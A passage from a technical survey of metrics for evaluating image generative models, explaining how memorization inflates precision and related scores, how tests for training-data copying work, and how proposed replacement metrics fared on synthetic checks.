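Three average distances can reveal the asymmetry of the spheres: real-to-real, generated-to-generated, and real-to-generated. If the real-to-generated distance is clearly smaller than the real-to-real distance and larger than the generated-to-generated distance, the generated set probably lies inside the real set, so precision is likely to be too high and recall too low. The reverse order suggests that precision is too low and recall too high. Opposite errors can cancel in these averages, as in the mixture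 of two spheres, so it is better to compute the averages separately for each class or cluster.

The evaluator can also measure how sensitive the scores are on the data at hand. To do this, they take a second set of real samples and score two versions of it, one with each feature vector moved 5% towards the mean and one with each moved 5% away from it. If precision differs greatly between the two versions, a similar difference between two models may be weak evidence of which one produces more realistic images.

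## Why a memorizing model scores high precision, and how to test for copying

A model memorizes when it reproduces individual training samples exactly or almost exactly. The copies add nothing new and may expose private or copyrighted data. Precision can't detect this copying and often increases because of it.

A copy of a reference image has the same feature vector as the original, so it sits at the centre of the original's ball and counts as realistic at every k. If the reference set is the whole training set, a model that only copies training images has a precision of 1. A perfect model, which draws new samples from the real distribution, scores lower because some of its samples fall outside every ball. In the Gaussian test of Naeem and colleagues, a perfect model's precision was 0.68.

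Many memorizing models copy only part of the time. If a share m of the output consists of copies of reference images, and the other samples pass with probability p, then

precision = m + (1 − m)p

If a quarter of a model's output is copied and its new samples are as good as a perfect model's (p = 0.68), its precision is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76. Copying can also hide bad samples. A model whose new samples pass half the time reaches the perfect model's 0.68 by copying 36% of its output, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

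If a model copies a fraction m of its output from the training set, its precision rises by m(1 − p), where p is its precision without copying. The gain is largest at small k, where p is lowest. Real ImageNet photographs had a precision of 0.51 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 3. By copying a quarter of its output, a model of that quality would gain 0.12 at k = 1 and 0.06 at k = 3.

### When the reference set holds only some of the training data

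A copy of a training image always passes if the original is in the reference set. Otherwise, it passes as often as any other real image that the reference set lacks. If the reference set contains a share f of the training data, and real images outside the reference set pass with probability p_real, the precision of a model that only copies is f + (1 − f)p_real. The next table assumes that p_real is 0.70 throughout.

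| Training set | Reference set | f | Precision of a pure copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| FFHQ, 70,000 images | 50,000 of them | 71% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 10,000 of them | 20% | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 50,000 of them | 3.9% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 10,000 of them | 0.8% | 0.70 |
| Any | Held-out images only | 0% | 0.70 |

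A small or held-out reference set removes nearly all of a memorizing model's advantage over a perfect model, but it does not penalize copying, so the memorizing model still scores as well as real data.

Vashist and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows what such a copier would score on ImageNet, because they used real training photographs in place of generated images. Precision at k = 1 was 0.51 whether they used 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 photographs, while FID fell from 4.13 to 1.37 to 0.85 as the number grew. They describe the photographs as the output of a perfect generator, but a model that had only stored them would produce the same set.

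The trained generator iMF-XL/2 had a precision of 0.52 under the same settings, so precision couldn't distinguish it from a store of photographs. With 50,000 photographs, only 4% of the training set, the store also gets a better FID than Priming-L, which had an FID of 0.93 with 100,000 generated images in the benchmark of Vashist and colleagues. They conclude that a low FID is not enough to show that a model has learned the full distribution.

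A method that copied real patients' records and added random noise won a 2020 contest for generating synthetic intensive-care records. The organizers judged entries by how well prediction models performed when trained on the synthetic records. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) rescored the 16 entries. The winner's precision and recall, as the paper defines them, were competitive with those of the other entries.

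### Recall falls only if the copies repeat

A model that outputs every training image once has a recall of 1 against the training set, because each reference image is identical to a generated one. A model that picks stored images at random will repeat some of them, so 50,000 picks from 50,000 stored images will include only about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the images.

Repeated images also shrink the balls, and enough repeats shrink them to nothing. In the duplication test of Vashist and colleagues, described earlier, recall fell from 0.713 to 0.674 when 40,000 of the 50,000 photographs were different, and to zero when every photograph appeared five times. A model that had stored all of CIFAR-10 would therefore lose some recall. One that had stored all of ImageNet would lose almost none, because 98% of 50,000 random picks from 1.28 million images are different.

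Whether recall is zero also depends on the reference set, because a ball with zero radius still contains any image identical to its center. Suppose a model stores 10,000 of 50,000 training images and outputs each five times. With k = 3, the balls around the generated images have zero radius, because each image's three nearest neighbors are copies of it. If the reference set is the whole training set, recall is 0.2 and precision is 1.

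*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* examines how few training images a model could store and still score as well as the full training set. For the ball-based scores, the model needs to store only the two images farthest apart, as described earlier, unless the evaluator requires equal numbers of real and generated samples. For the older clustering method, it needs to store one image per cluster and repeat each in proportion to the cluster's size, so 20 images are enough with the usual settings.

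### Density and distance scores have the same weakness

Copying also raises density, which is the average number of real balls that contain a generated sample, divided by k. A copy of a reference image lies in the original's own ball and in the ball of every other reference image that has the original among its k nearest neighbours. There are k such images on average, so a model that outputs each reference image once has a density of (k + 1)/k, which is 2 at k = 1 and 1.2 at k = 5. A perfect model has a density of 1.

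The memorizing model has a coverage of 1, because the ball around each real sample contains that sample's copy. A perfect model's coverage is 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.97 at k = 5. Symmetric precision doesn't detect the copying either, because each copy lies in the ball around its original and the original lies in the ball around the copy.

Scores that use plain distances reward copying even more. The fidelity half of Chamfer distance is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest reference image, so lower is better, and a copy of a reference image contributes zero. If a quarter of a model's images are such copies, its score improves by a quarter. If the reference set lacks the originals, copies again score the same as a perfect generator's images. Stored ImageNet photographs scored between 10.59 and 10.61, and iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50.

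Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, tested whether the precision-recall curve of Sajjadi and colleagues detects copying. Their model placed a small Gaussian on each training point in a plane and drew new points from these Gaussians. Narrowing the Gaussians turned the output into copies of the training data, but neither the curve nor the Fréchet distance changed noticeably as the width shrank below its best value.

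### Looking at nearest neighbours

The simplest check for copying is to show some generated images next to their nearest training images. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) gives two reasons why this can miss copies. If the search compares pixels, a copy shifted by a few pixels can be closer to a different training image than to its original. A handful of examples may also not represent the rest of the output. If one image in 1,000 is a copy, a random sample of 100 images contains no copies about 90% of the time.

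Comparing feature vectors reduces the first problem, and searching the whole output solves the second. The evaluator then needs a rule for how close a generated sample must be to a training sample to count as a copy.

### Authenticity

For each generated sample, Alaa and colleagues find the nearest training sample, then find that training sample's own nearest neighbour in the training set. If the generated sample is at least as close to the training sample as this neighbour is, they call it unauthentic. Otherwise, they call it authentic. Authenticity is the share of generated samples that are authentic.

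This is equivalent to checking whether a generated sample lies in the k = 1 ball of its nearest training sample. In the earlier example on a line, the training samples are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the generated samples are 0.5, 2.5, 9 and 12. The first three generated samples lie in the ball of their nearest training sample, so they count as unauthentic. Authenticity is therefore 1/4, although none of the four is a copy.

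If the training set is the reference set, every unauthentic sample also counts towards precision at k = 1. In the example, the same three samples give a precision of 3/4. A model can therefore score lower on authenticity just by producing more realistic samples.

Even a perfect model has low authenticity. One of its samples is unauthentic whenever it and a training sample are each other's nearest neighbours. With many samples on a line, this happens two thirds of the time, so a model that never copies has an authenticity of only 0.33. For evenly spread data in many dimensions, the value is about 0.5. Alaa and colleagues generated records of Brazilian COVID-19 patients and took an authenticity of 0.4 to mean that 60% of patients may have had information exposed. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare the result with the authenticity of real records that were not used for training,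 which might have scored about the same.

### The three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues build this comparison into their test, called C_T. It uses the training set, a held-out set of real samples and a generated set:

1. For each held-out and generated sample, find the distance to the nearest training sample.
2. Compare every generated sample with every held-out one, and count the pairs in which the generated sample is farther from the training set. Call this count U.
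3. With n held-out and m generated samples, a perfect model gives U = mn/2 on average. Compute how far U is from this value in standard deviations:

   Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

4. Divide the feature space into cells by clustering the training data, compute Z in each cell, and average the results, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out samples.

A strongly negative result means that the generated samples are closer to the training data than unseen real samples are. For example, if a single cell has 1,000 held-out and 1,000 generated samples, and the generated sample is farther from the training data in 45% of the million pairs, Z is −50,000/12,913 ≈ −3.9.

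The cells matter because copies and bad samples can cancel out. Suppose 40% of a model's samples are exact copies, which are never farther from the training data than a held-out sample. If the other 60% are poor and are farther away in five pairs out of six, the overall share of such pairs is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, the same as for a perfect model. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives an example with these shares of copies and noisy samples, in which the test did not detect the copying.

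"Data-Copying in Generative Models: A Formal Framework" defines copying for one training sample at a time. A generated sample is a copy of the training sample x if it lies in some ball around x that holds at most a small share γ of the real distribution and at least λ times as large a share of the model's distribution as of the real one. With λ = 10, for example, a ball that holds 0.01% of real images must hold at least 0.1% of generated ones. The copy rate is the share of generated samples that are copies, which would be 40% in the paper's example.

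The real share of such a small ball is hard to measure because the ball may contain no real sample except x. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the share of a larger ball around the same point and scale it down, assuming that the real distribution is smooth. They prove that no method can work reliably without some assumption of this kind.

#### A model can fail the test without copying

Generated samples can be close to the training data just because they are typical. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) demonstrates this with a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions as the real distribution. The model sampled from a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.7, without using the 200 training samples. Its Meehan statistic was −9.8, a very strong signal of copying, while a model that copied a fifth of its samples scored only −3.7.

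Truncation concentrates a model's output in the same way. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes, and C_T stayed well below zero until they had almost removed the truncation. They suggest that BigGAN puts too much of its output near the training images, but the model's lack of variety could produce a negative C_T without any copying.

Stein and colleagues looked for this problem in real generators by computing authenticity and C_T for their 13 CIFAR-10 models, then repeating the calculation with unseen test images in place of the training set. A model can't have memorized images it never saw, so a score that measures memorization should change. Both scores barely changed. The researchers suspect that authenticity mostly reflects image fidelity and that C_T mostly reflects a loss of variety. Authenticity's close relation to precision at k = 1 supports the first suspicion,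 and the narrow Gaussian supports the second.

In a controlled test, both scores changed as Stein and colleagues made all the samples increasingly similar to the training images. The scores can therefore track copying when nothing else varies, but they are unreliable for comparing models that also differ in quality and variety.

### Calibrated distance to the training images

Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated distance. The raw distance between two images is misleading because some images are close to many others. A plain blue sky has a small pixel distance to any other plain blue sky. The calibrated distance is the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, divided by its average distance to a larger group of nearby training images. A low value means the generated image is unusually close to one training image.

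Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, use a simpler rule with only two neighbours. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images, a generated image is a copy when

d₁² ≤ c × d₂²

Researchers often set c to 1/3, so a generated image counts as a copy if its nearest training image is less than about 0.58 times as far away as the second-nearest. Distances of 10 and 20 meet this rule, but 10 and 15 do not. Gegenfurtner and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that the rule becomes meaningless when the training set contains duplicates, as CIFAR-10 does. If a copied image appears twice in the training set, d₁ and d₂ are equal and the rule misses the copy. This problem is serious because models are especially likely to memorize duplicated images.

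Stein and colleagues used the calibrated pixel distance to search 100,000 images from each of their 41 models for copies of training images. Most of the CIFAR-10 models reproduced training images. The researchers found no conclusive pixel-level copies from models trained on ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN-Bedroom. Some ImageNet and bedroom models produced images with the same content as a training image but different pixels. For DiT-XL/2, fewer than 0.5% of images were close matches of this kind. The search would miss images assembled from parts of several training images, and the researchers describe the method as labour-intensive because it needs manual tuning.

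### Exact tests

The methods so far give a score or a list of suspicious images, but no reliable estimate of how often chance alone would produce the same result. Majhi and Bagchi provide one in an October 2026 paper. Their test starts with equal numbers of training and held-out images, ideally from a random split of one collection. If a model has not memorized its training images, its output may still resemble the collection, but it should not tend to resemble the training half more than the held-out half.

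The test has four steps:

1. Set a very small radius. They use a quarter of the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour.
2. Count the generated images within this radius of a training image, and subtract the number within it of a held-out image.
3. Pool the real images, relabel a random half as "training" and the rest as "held-out", and compute the difference again. Repeat this B times.
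4. The p-value is (1 + the number of relabellings with a difference at least as large as the original) / (1 + B).

With B = 199, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200 = 0.005. If the split is random and the model has not memorized, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size or feature network.

Relabelling the real samples keeps the test from mistaking typical samples for copies. The narrow Gaussian's samples are close to every real sample, including those it could not have seen, so exchanging the training and held-out labels makes little difference. Even with Meehan's statistic in place of the count, the p-value was 0.91 for the narrow Gaussian, compared with 0.0005 for the model that copied a fifth of its samples.

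The choice of statistic still matters. Majhi and Bagchi tested 29 generators trained on CIFAR-10 or parts of it, and set aside one whose copying was borderline. Of the rest, four copied at least a fifth of their output and 24 copied almost nothing. Every statistic in the next table detected all four copiers, but some also flagged generators among the other 24. These results use randomly split real images wherever possible.

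| Statistic | How they judged significance | Flagged, of 24 that copied almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Meehan's rank statistic | Normal distribution | 10 |
| Meehan's rank statistic | Relabelling | 5 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image | Relabelling | 7 |
| Count within the small radius | Relabelling | 0 |

The generators that relabelling flagged may well depend on their training images, as an overfitted model does. But a model can depend on its training images without reproducing them, and only the count within a small radius distinguished dependence from copying.

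The count is also more sensitive than the share of samples nearest to a training image. When the researchers planted 10 copies among 500 samples from a model that copied nothing, the count detected them in every trial, while the share needed 50 copies. The researchers prefer a more elaborate statistic, which combines counts over all smaller radii and estimates how many different training images were copied. It flagged one of the 24 generators, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% significance level.

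Their diffusion models show how strongly copying depends on the amount of training data. The p-values here come from the more elaborate statistic.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
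| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

For the model with 50,000 training images, the search covered only 2,000 of them, so finding no copies doesn't rule out copies of the others. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule out copying either. The longer training run had a borderline result, but 24 of the model's 500 samples were copies.

#### Testing single images

A lawyer or a patient may want to know whether a model reproduces one particular image. Majhi and Bagchi test this for text-to-image models by generating pictures from the image's caption and measuring how closely they resemble it. They do the same for control images that the model has not memorized. With N controls, the p-value is (1 + the number of controls whose generated pictures resemble them at least as closely) / (N + 1). When they test many images, they use a standard correction to limit the expected share of findings that are false.

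The controls need their own captions and their own generated pictures. Comparing each image with random images instead wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, because a picture generated from a caption resembles the captioned image more than it resembles a random one, even without memorization. With matched controls and false findings limited to 5%, the test identified 36 of 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of images that Stable Diffusion is known to reproduce. Using each image's closest match rather than its typical one raised this to 46, because some models copy an image only occasionally.

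A developer who can retrain the model has another option. van den Burg and Williams measure how much more probable a training sample becomes when the model has trained on it:

memorization score = log P(sample | trained with it) − log P(sample | trained without it)

A memorization score of 10 means the training sample is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under a model trained with it as under one trained without it. To avoid retraining once per sample, the method leaves out a whole group of samples at a time and averages over several rounds. It finds memorized samples that nearest-neighbour searches miss, but it requires a model that assigns a probability to each sample, and GANs do not.

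### A procedure to run beside precision

An evaluator with access to the training data can check for copying as follows:

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates from the data, then set aside a random part before training. Otherwise a held-out image may have a twin in the training set.
2. Compute precision against the held-out images, then against a random set of training images of the same size. The expected gap is m × f × (1 − p_real), where m is now the share of all output that copies any training image.
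3. Find the nearest training images for every generated image. Search the whole training set, because a copy's original may not be in the reference set. Use both feature vectors and pixels, and include mirrored versions if the developers used them in training.
4. Rank the generated images by calibrated distance and look at the closest few hundred pairs.
5. Do the same search for held-out images, to see how often unseen real images come equally close to a training image by chance.
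6. Run the relabelling test on the number of near-duplicates, with as many held-out images as possible.
7. Report the number of images searched, the number of copies, the distance and threshold, and the p-value.

The gap in the second step is useful only when the reference set contains much of the training data. If it contains all the training data and p_real is 0.68, a gap of 0.08 implies that a quarter of the output is copied (0.08/(1 − 0.68)). On ImageNet with 10,000 reference images, the same amount of copying would produce a gap of about 0.001, which is too small to detect.

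If the search finds no copies among N randomly generated images, the true copying rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 50,000 images, that is about one in 17,000. The bound covers only copies that the chosen distance can detect, so a model that recoloured its training images could still pass the test.

If the search finds copies, the evaluator should remove them and recompute precision against the held-out images to measure how realistic the model's new images are. The copy rate is the share of the model's output that is not new.

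## Choosing among the proposed replacements

Most proposed replacements still compare nearby samples, as the 2019 precision and recall do, but change one part of the calculation. The part they change determines which fault they can fix.

### New ways to estimate the support

α-precision and β-recall, which Alaa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as authenticity, use one large ball instead of thousands of small ones. A neural network first learns to map the real samples into a compact ball. For each α between 0 and 1, the evaluator finds the smallest ball that contains a share α of the real samples. P_α is the share of generated samples inside it. A perfect model has P_α = α at every α, and the summary score measures the departure from that line:

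integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα

This design targets outliers, which stay outside the ball until α is close to 1. But the score doesn't measure fidelity alone. It is 0 if a model's samples all lie far outside the real data, because P_α is then 0 and the integral is 1/2. It is also 0 if they all lie at the centre of the ball, because P_α is then 1 and the integral is again 1/2, even though every sample is typical of the real data.

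β-recall has the same form. Its large ball contains a share β of the generated samples. A real sample counts as covered if the nearest generated sample in that ball also lies in the real sample's own k-nearest-neighbour ball.

P-precision and P-recall, by Park and Kim, keep a ball around every sample but give all balls in a set the same radius R. They set R to 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour, so an outlier can't have an oversized ball. They also replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. A real sample at distance d from a generated sample y contributes 1 − d/R if d is below R, and nothing otherwise. Treating the contributions as independent gives

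score(y) = 1 − Π (dᵢ/R), multiplied over all real samples within R of y

P-precision is the average of these scores, and P-recall is the same average with the two sets swapped. In the earlier example on a line, with k = 1, the average distance between neighbouring real samples is 2, so R is 2.4. The generated samples at 0.5, 2.5, 9 and 12 score 0.96, 0.87, 0.17 and 0. P-precision is 0.50, compared with a precision of 0.75, mainly because the doubtful sample at 9 now scores so low.

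*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* found that P-precision barely changed when a generated Gaussian moved slightly away from the real one. P-precision and P-recall also drifted as the share of noise images rose equally in the real and generated sets, even though the two sets still matched. The original code ran out of memory with 50,000 samples in each set.

### Limits on how much one sample can count

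In the 2019 precision, a single real sample can make any number of generated samples count as realistic. In *Precision Recall Cover*, Cheema and Urner (2023) require more than one real sample nearby. Precision cover draws a ball around each generated sample, out to its k′-th nearest generated neighbour, and counts the sample if the ball contains at least k real samples. Recall cover swaps the real and generated sets. Cheema and Urner keep k′ at about three times k. Their definition is the one to implement, because the appendix of Räisä and colleagues reverses the inequality.

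Unlike the 2019 scores, precision and recall cover come with proofs. Cheema and Urner show that the method recognises well-covered regions if k exceeds 9((d + 1) ln(2m) + ln(8/δ)). Here d is the number of dimensions, m is the number of generated samples, and δ sets the allowed chance of error. With d = 64, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, k must exceed 5,800, so each ball would contain more than half of the generated samples. In practice k is below ten, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

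Clipped Density repairs density in three steps. It shrinks every real ball that is larger than the median ball to the median radius. It then limits each generated sample's contribution to 1:

unscaled score = (1/M) Σ min(number of real balls that contain y / k, 1)

Finally, it divides by the score that the real samples get against each other, and caps the result at 1.

The first step, shrinking the balls, reduced density from 2.47 to 0.00 for RESFLOW, the CIFAR-10 model whose images almost nobody mistook for real. Before shrinking, 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained no generated image, while four contained more than 10,000 each. The photographs at the centres of those four showed a nearly uniform grey ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse that seemed to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand.

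Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real ball instead of asking whether there is at least one:

unscaled score = (1/N) Σ min(number of generated samples in the ball around x / k, 1)

With k = 5 and large sets of equal size, this formula gives a perfect model 0.75 and a set that is half noise 0.47. A calibration step converts these values to 1 and 0.5, so a score of 0.4 means the set scores the same as a mixture of 40% real samples and 60% noise.

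CADMA, from November 2026, limits each generated sample to covering one real sample. It draws balls around the real samples, using 70 neighbours by default and capping each radius at the average. It then pairs real samples with generated samples inside their balls, using each sample at most once and forming as many pairs as possible. With N samples in each set, *CADMA* defines three scores:

- capacity-aware coverage = pairs / N
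- mode-dropping score = coverage − capacity-aware coverage
- mode-collapse score = (generated samples inside any real ball − pairs) / N

Suppose there are five real cats and five real dogs, and the model generates nine cats and one dog. If every ball contains all the animals of its own kind, ordinary coverage is 1. The real and generated animals can form only five cat pairs and one dog pair, so capacity-aware coverage is 0.6. The precision-recall curve of Sajjadi and colleagues has the same value at λ = 1. The other two scores are both 0.4, because four real dogs and four generated cats have no partner.

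The name "mode-dropping score" is misleading because the score detects kinds of sample that have become rare but misses those that have disappeared. If the model produces ten cats and no dogs, for example, coverage and capacity-aware coverage are both 0.5, so the score is 0.

### Distances instead of balls

The Chamfer distance of Vashist and colleagues averages nearest-neighbor distances instead of checking whether samples fall inside balls. This is meant to detect small differences that a yes-or-no test discards. Its fidelity score averages the distance from each generated sample to the nearest real one, and its coverage score averages the distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both.

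The scores gave correct results in several tests where ball-based scores did poorly. On the two pentagons, where precision and recall were both 1, the distances are 0.72 for fidelity and 0.66 for coverage instead of zero. When 100 ImageNet classes grew from 10% to 90% of the images, the coverage distance rose from 10.09 to 11.14, while recall moved slightly in the wrong direction. The calculation is also faster, taking 4 seconds with 100,000 samples in each set, compared with 52 for precision and recall.

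A Chamfer distance has no fixed scale, and a flawed model can score better than a perfect one. For example, if real samples are spread over a sphere of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and each set has 10,000 samples, a perfect model's samples are about 1.37 from their nearest real neighbours. A model that always produces the centre point is exactly 1 from every real sample, so it scores better on both fidelity and coverage, although its samples have no variety and none lie on the sphere. With a real feature network, there may be no image that maps to the centre point, but a generator whose features lie too close to the mean could gain the same advantage.

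### The checks of Räisä and colleagues

Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of scores on the same artificial data: the 2019 precision and recall, density and coverage, α-precision and β-recall, precision and recall cover, symmetric precision and recall, and P-precision and P-recall. Most checks used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, many in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. They averaged each score over ten repeats and used a program to decide whether it had passed. To pass a check, a score had to pass every variation of it.

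Most checks contain two tests. The first covers the score's general behaviour. For example, as one Gaussian moves past another, the score must be at least 0.2 higher where they coincide than at either end. The second covers exact values, so the score must be within 0.05 of 1 where the distributions are identical and within 0.05 of 0 where they hardly overlap. When a model's output is much wider than the real data, a diversity score may be either high or low, provided it is consistent.

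The cubes in the last two rows below overlap by a fifth of their volume. For these rows, a score must be near 0.2 to pass the first test and must settle by 1,000 samples to pass the second. In the stretched column, a score must stay the same to pass the first test.

| Check | Precision, first test | Precision, second test | Recall, first test | Recall, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussian | pass | fail | pass | fail |
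| Shifted Gaussian with one outlier | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Shifted Gaussian with a heavy-tailed column | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Gaussian of the wrong width | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| One column stretched | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| One wrong dimension among many | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Clusters removed one at a time | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Nine of ten clusters reduced together | pass | fail | fail | fail |
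| Clusters missing, then invented | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Two clusters replaced by one wide one | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Spheres of different radius | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Ball surrounded by a ring | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Whole numbers against continuous ones | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Overlapping cubes, both sets growing | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Overlapping cubes, generated set growing | fail | pass | fail | fail |

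Precision passed 11 of the 30 tests and recall passed 9. Many of the failures on exact values occur because, in 64 dimensions, even a perfect model's precision is far below 1. These failures matter less to someone who compares the model's score with the score of held-out real data.

The next table shows the number of passes for all six pairs. It also includes Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, which *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* evaluated with the same code.

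| Pair | Fidelity, first tests (of 15) | Fidelity, all (of 30) | Diversity, first tests (of 15) | Diversity, all (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 9 | 18 | 6 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 7 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Precision and recall cover | 5 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| P-precision and P-recall | 10 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
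| Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage | 10 | 19 | 8 | 14 |

Differences of one or two passes mean little. A rerun of the original six pairs in the paper that introduced the clipped scores changed 7 of the 360 results, because the code chose different random seeds in each session. In the rerun, precision passed 12 tests and recall passed 7. Density passed 17 and coverage 13, so the clipped scores did only slightly better than the scores they modify.

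### What every score failed

None of these 14 scores passed the first test on one wrong dimension among many. In that test, the generated samples are off by six standard deviations in one dimension and correct in up to 1,000 others. As in the earlier example of a table with 100 columns, the correct dimensions hide the error, which here changes the total distance by less than 1%. α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing, with the help of their trained network.

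The scores also failed to reach 0.2 on the overlapping cubes. An overlap of 0.2 requires shifting one cube by 0.8 of its side in one dimension, but by only 0.025 along each axis in 64 dimensions, because 0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 0.2. The cube then moves a total distance of 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically 3.3 apart. Four fifths of the generated samples lie outside the real cube, but only slightly. A user would probably accept nearly all of them, so this failure counts against the support definition as much as against the scores.

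Every score also failed the check on whole numbers, so an evaluator still has to compare the columns of a table one at a time.

### Is every current score flawed?

Räisä and colleagues conclude that "all current generative fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed", but they did not test quite all of them. They left out precision-recall curves because they wanted metrics that give a single number, and a pair of topology-based metrics because the computation had not finished after 30 minutes on 1,000 two-dimensional samples.

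One objection to testing scores on artificial data is that such data lack the complexity of real data. The reply is that simple data isolate one fault at a time and have a known right answer, and that a score which fails on them is unlikely to work in harder settings. This justifies treating a failed check as a warning, but the number of checks a score passes doesn't predict how useful it is for images. Symmetric precision passed one check fewer than ordinary precision, yet it agreed with human judgement on CIFAR-10, where ordinary precision with the same features did not.

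Another objection is that some tests may be irrelevant or wrong. Räisä and colleagues reply that every score fails so many tests that removing a few would not make it acceptable. Every score failed the same seven of the 30 tests. Recall passed only 9 of the other 23, so the reply holds for recall. It is less convincing for density, which passed 18, and for Clipped Density, which passed 19.

The developers of the clipped scores dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two, it scored 0.947 and 0.941 on identical distributions, just under the required 0.95. The other two checks require the diversity score to stay high when a model adds invented clusters. With a fixed number of samples, those clusters leave fewer samples for the real ones, so a score that accounts for proportions should fall. Both objections are reasonable, and accepting them would raise Clipped Coverage from 14 passes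 to 18. The GICDM correction for hubness raises the count further, partly by changing another disputed criterion.

The last objection is that an imperfect score can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, and don't expect a score to pass every check. They ask users to show that the faults of their chosen score don't arise or don't matter on their data. This is sensible but hard, because a real data set can contain outliers, rare classes and high-dimensional effects at once. Deliberately damaging one half of the real data, as described earlier, gives more direct evidence.

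### Why developers' own tests are weak evidence

Most papers that propose a score test it mainly on the fault it was built to fix. Park and Kim added an outlier to a Gaussian, and Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed used the spheres that had motivated their symmetric scores. Such a test shows that the score fixes that fault but can't show whether it introduces others. Symmetric precision passed both tests on spheres but failed every test on missing clusters, where fidelity should have stayed high.

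A score can fail even on its developers' own examples. Cheema and Urner, who proposed precision cover, also came up with the overlapping cubes and the ball inside a ring. Precision cover failed all six tests that Räisä and colleagues ran on these examples, although they did not always copy the original settings.

The comparison in *CADMA* has a similar limitation. It measures how far each diversity score deviates from an expected straight line in four tests, two on Gaussians and two on CIFAR-10. The average error was 0.027 for capacity-aware coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for coverage and 0.213 for recall. But in the two tests that shift samples from most clusters or classes to one, the line represents how much probability the two distributions share. Recall isn't meant to follow that line, because it estimates a quantity that should stay at 1 until a cluster disappears. The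 fair comparison is between capacity-aware coverage and Clipped Coverage, and their errors differ only slightly. *CADMA* doesn't include the checks of Räisä and colleagues.

### Which scores to use

An evaluator comparing two models can start with Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage. They passed as many of the first tests as any other pair, and they agreed with human judgement on three of four image data sets. The evaluator still needs the 2019 scores to compare the models with published results. If both models produce clean images, Chamfer distance may show a small difference in quality that ball-based scores miss, provided that the sets are the same size.

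When comparing models with different guidance or truncation, the evaluator should also report a mode-collapse score or recall, because coverage scores can rise even as variety falls. For StyleGAN bedrooms, Clipped Coverage rose when truncation went from ψ = 1 to 0.7, and fell only with stronger truncation. CADMA's main score, capacity-aware coverage, rose from 0.786 to 0.826 for DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance, while the mode-collapse score more than tripled, from 0.042 to 0.145.

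No score is enough on its own to judge a single model in absolute terms, and Räisä and colleagues warn against using one that way. An α-precision of 0.5 was about the best possible in their 64-dimensional Gaussian checks but indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. The clipped scores were designed for absolute judgements, and their calibration works for mixtures of real images and noise, but it doesn't match how well people can spot generated images. DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance has a Clipped Density of 1.00 on ImageNet, yet participants in the 2023 human study correctly classified two thirds of the images they saw as real or generated. LSGM-ODE has only 0.38 on CIFAR-10, where participants did little better than guessing. Part of the difference is that CIFAR-10 images are tiny and hard to judge, but a threshold such as 0.8 still can't mean the same thing on both data sets. An absolute judgement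 also needs the score of held-out real data and a test of the intended use, such as people's ratings or the accuracy of a classifier trained on the output.

For mode dropping, the choice depends on whether a kind of sample is missing from the generated set or only rare. Recall can detect missing kinds, while Clipped Coverage and capacity-aware coverage respond to both missing and rare ones. CADMA also identifies the individual samples behind its scores, which is often more useful to a developer than the scores themselves. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the real images that no generated image covered included old-style aircraft and roosters, and the model produced too few ostrich-like birds and too many red cars.

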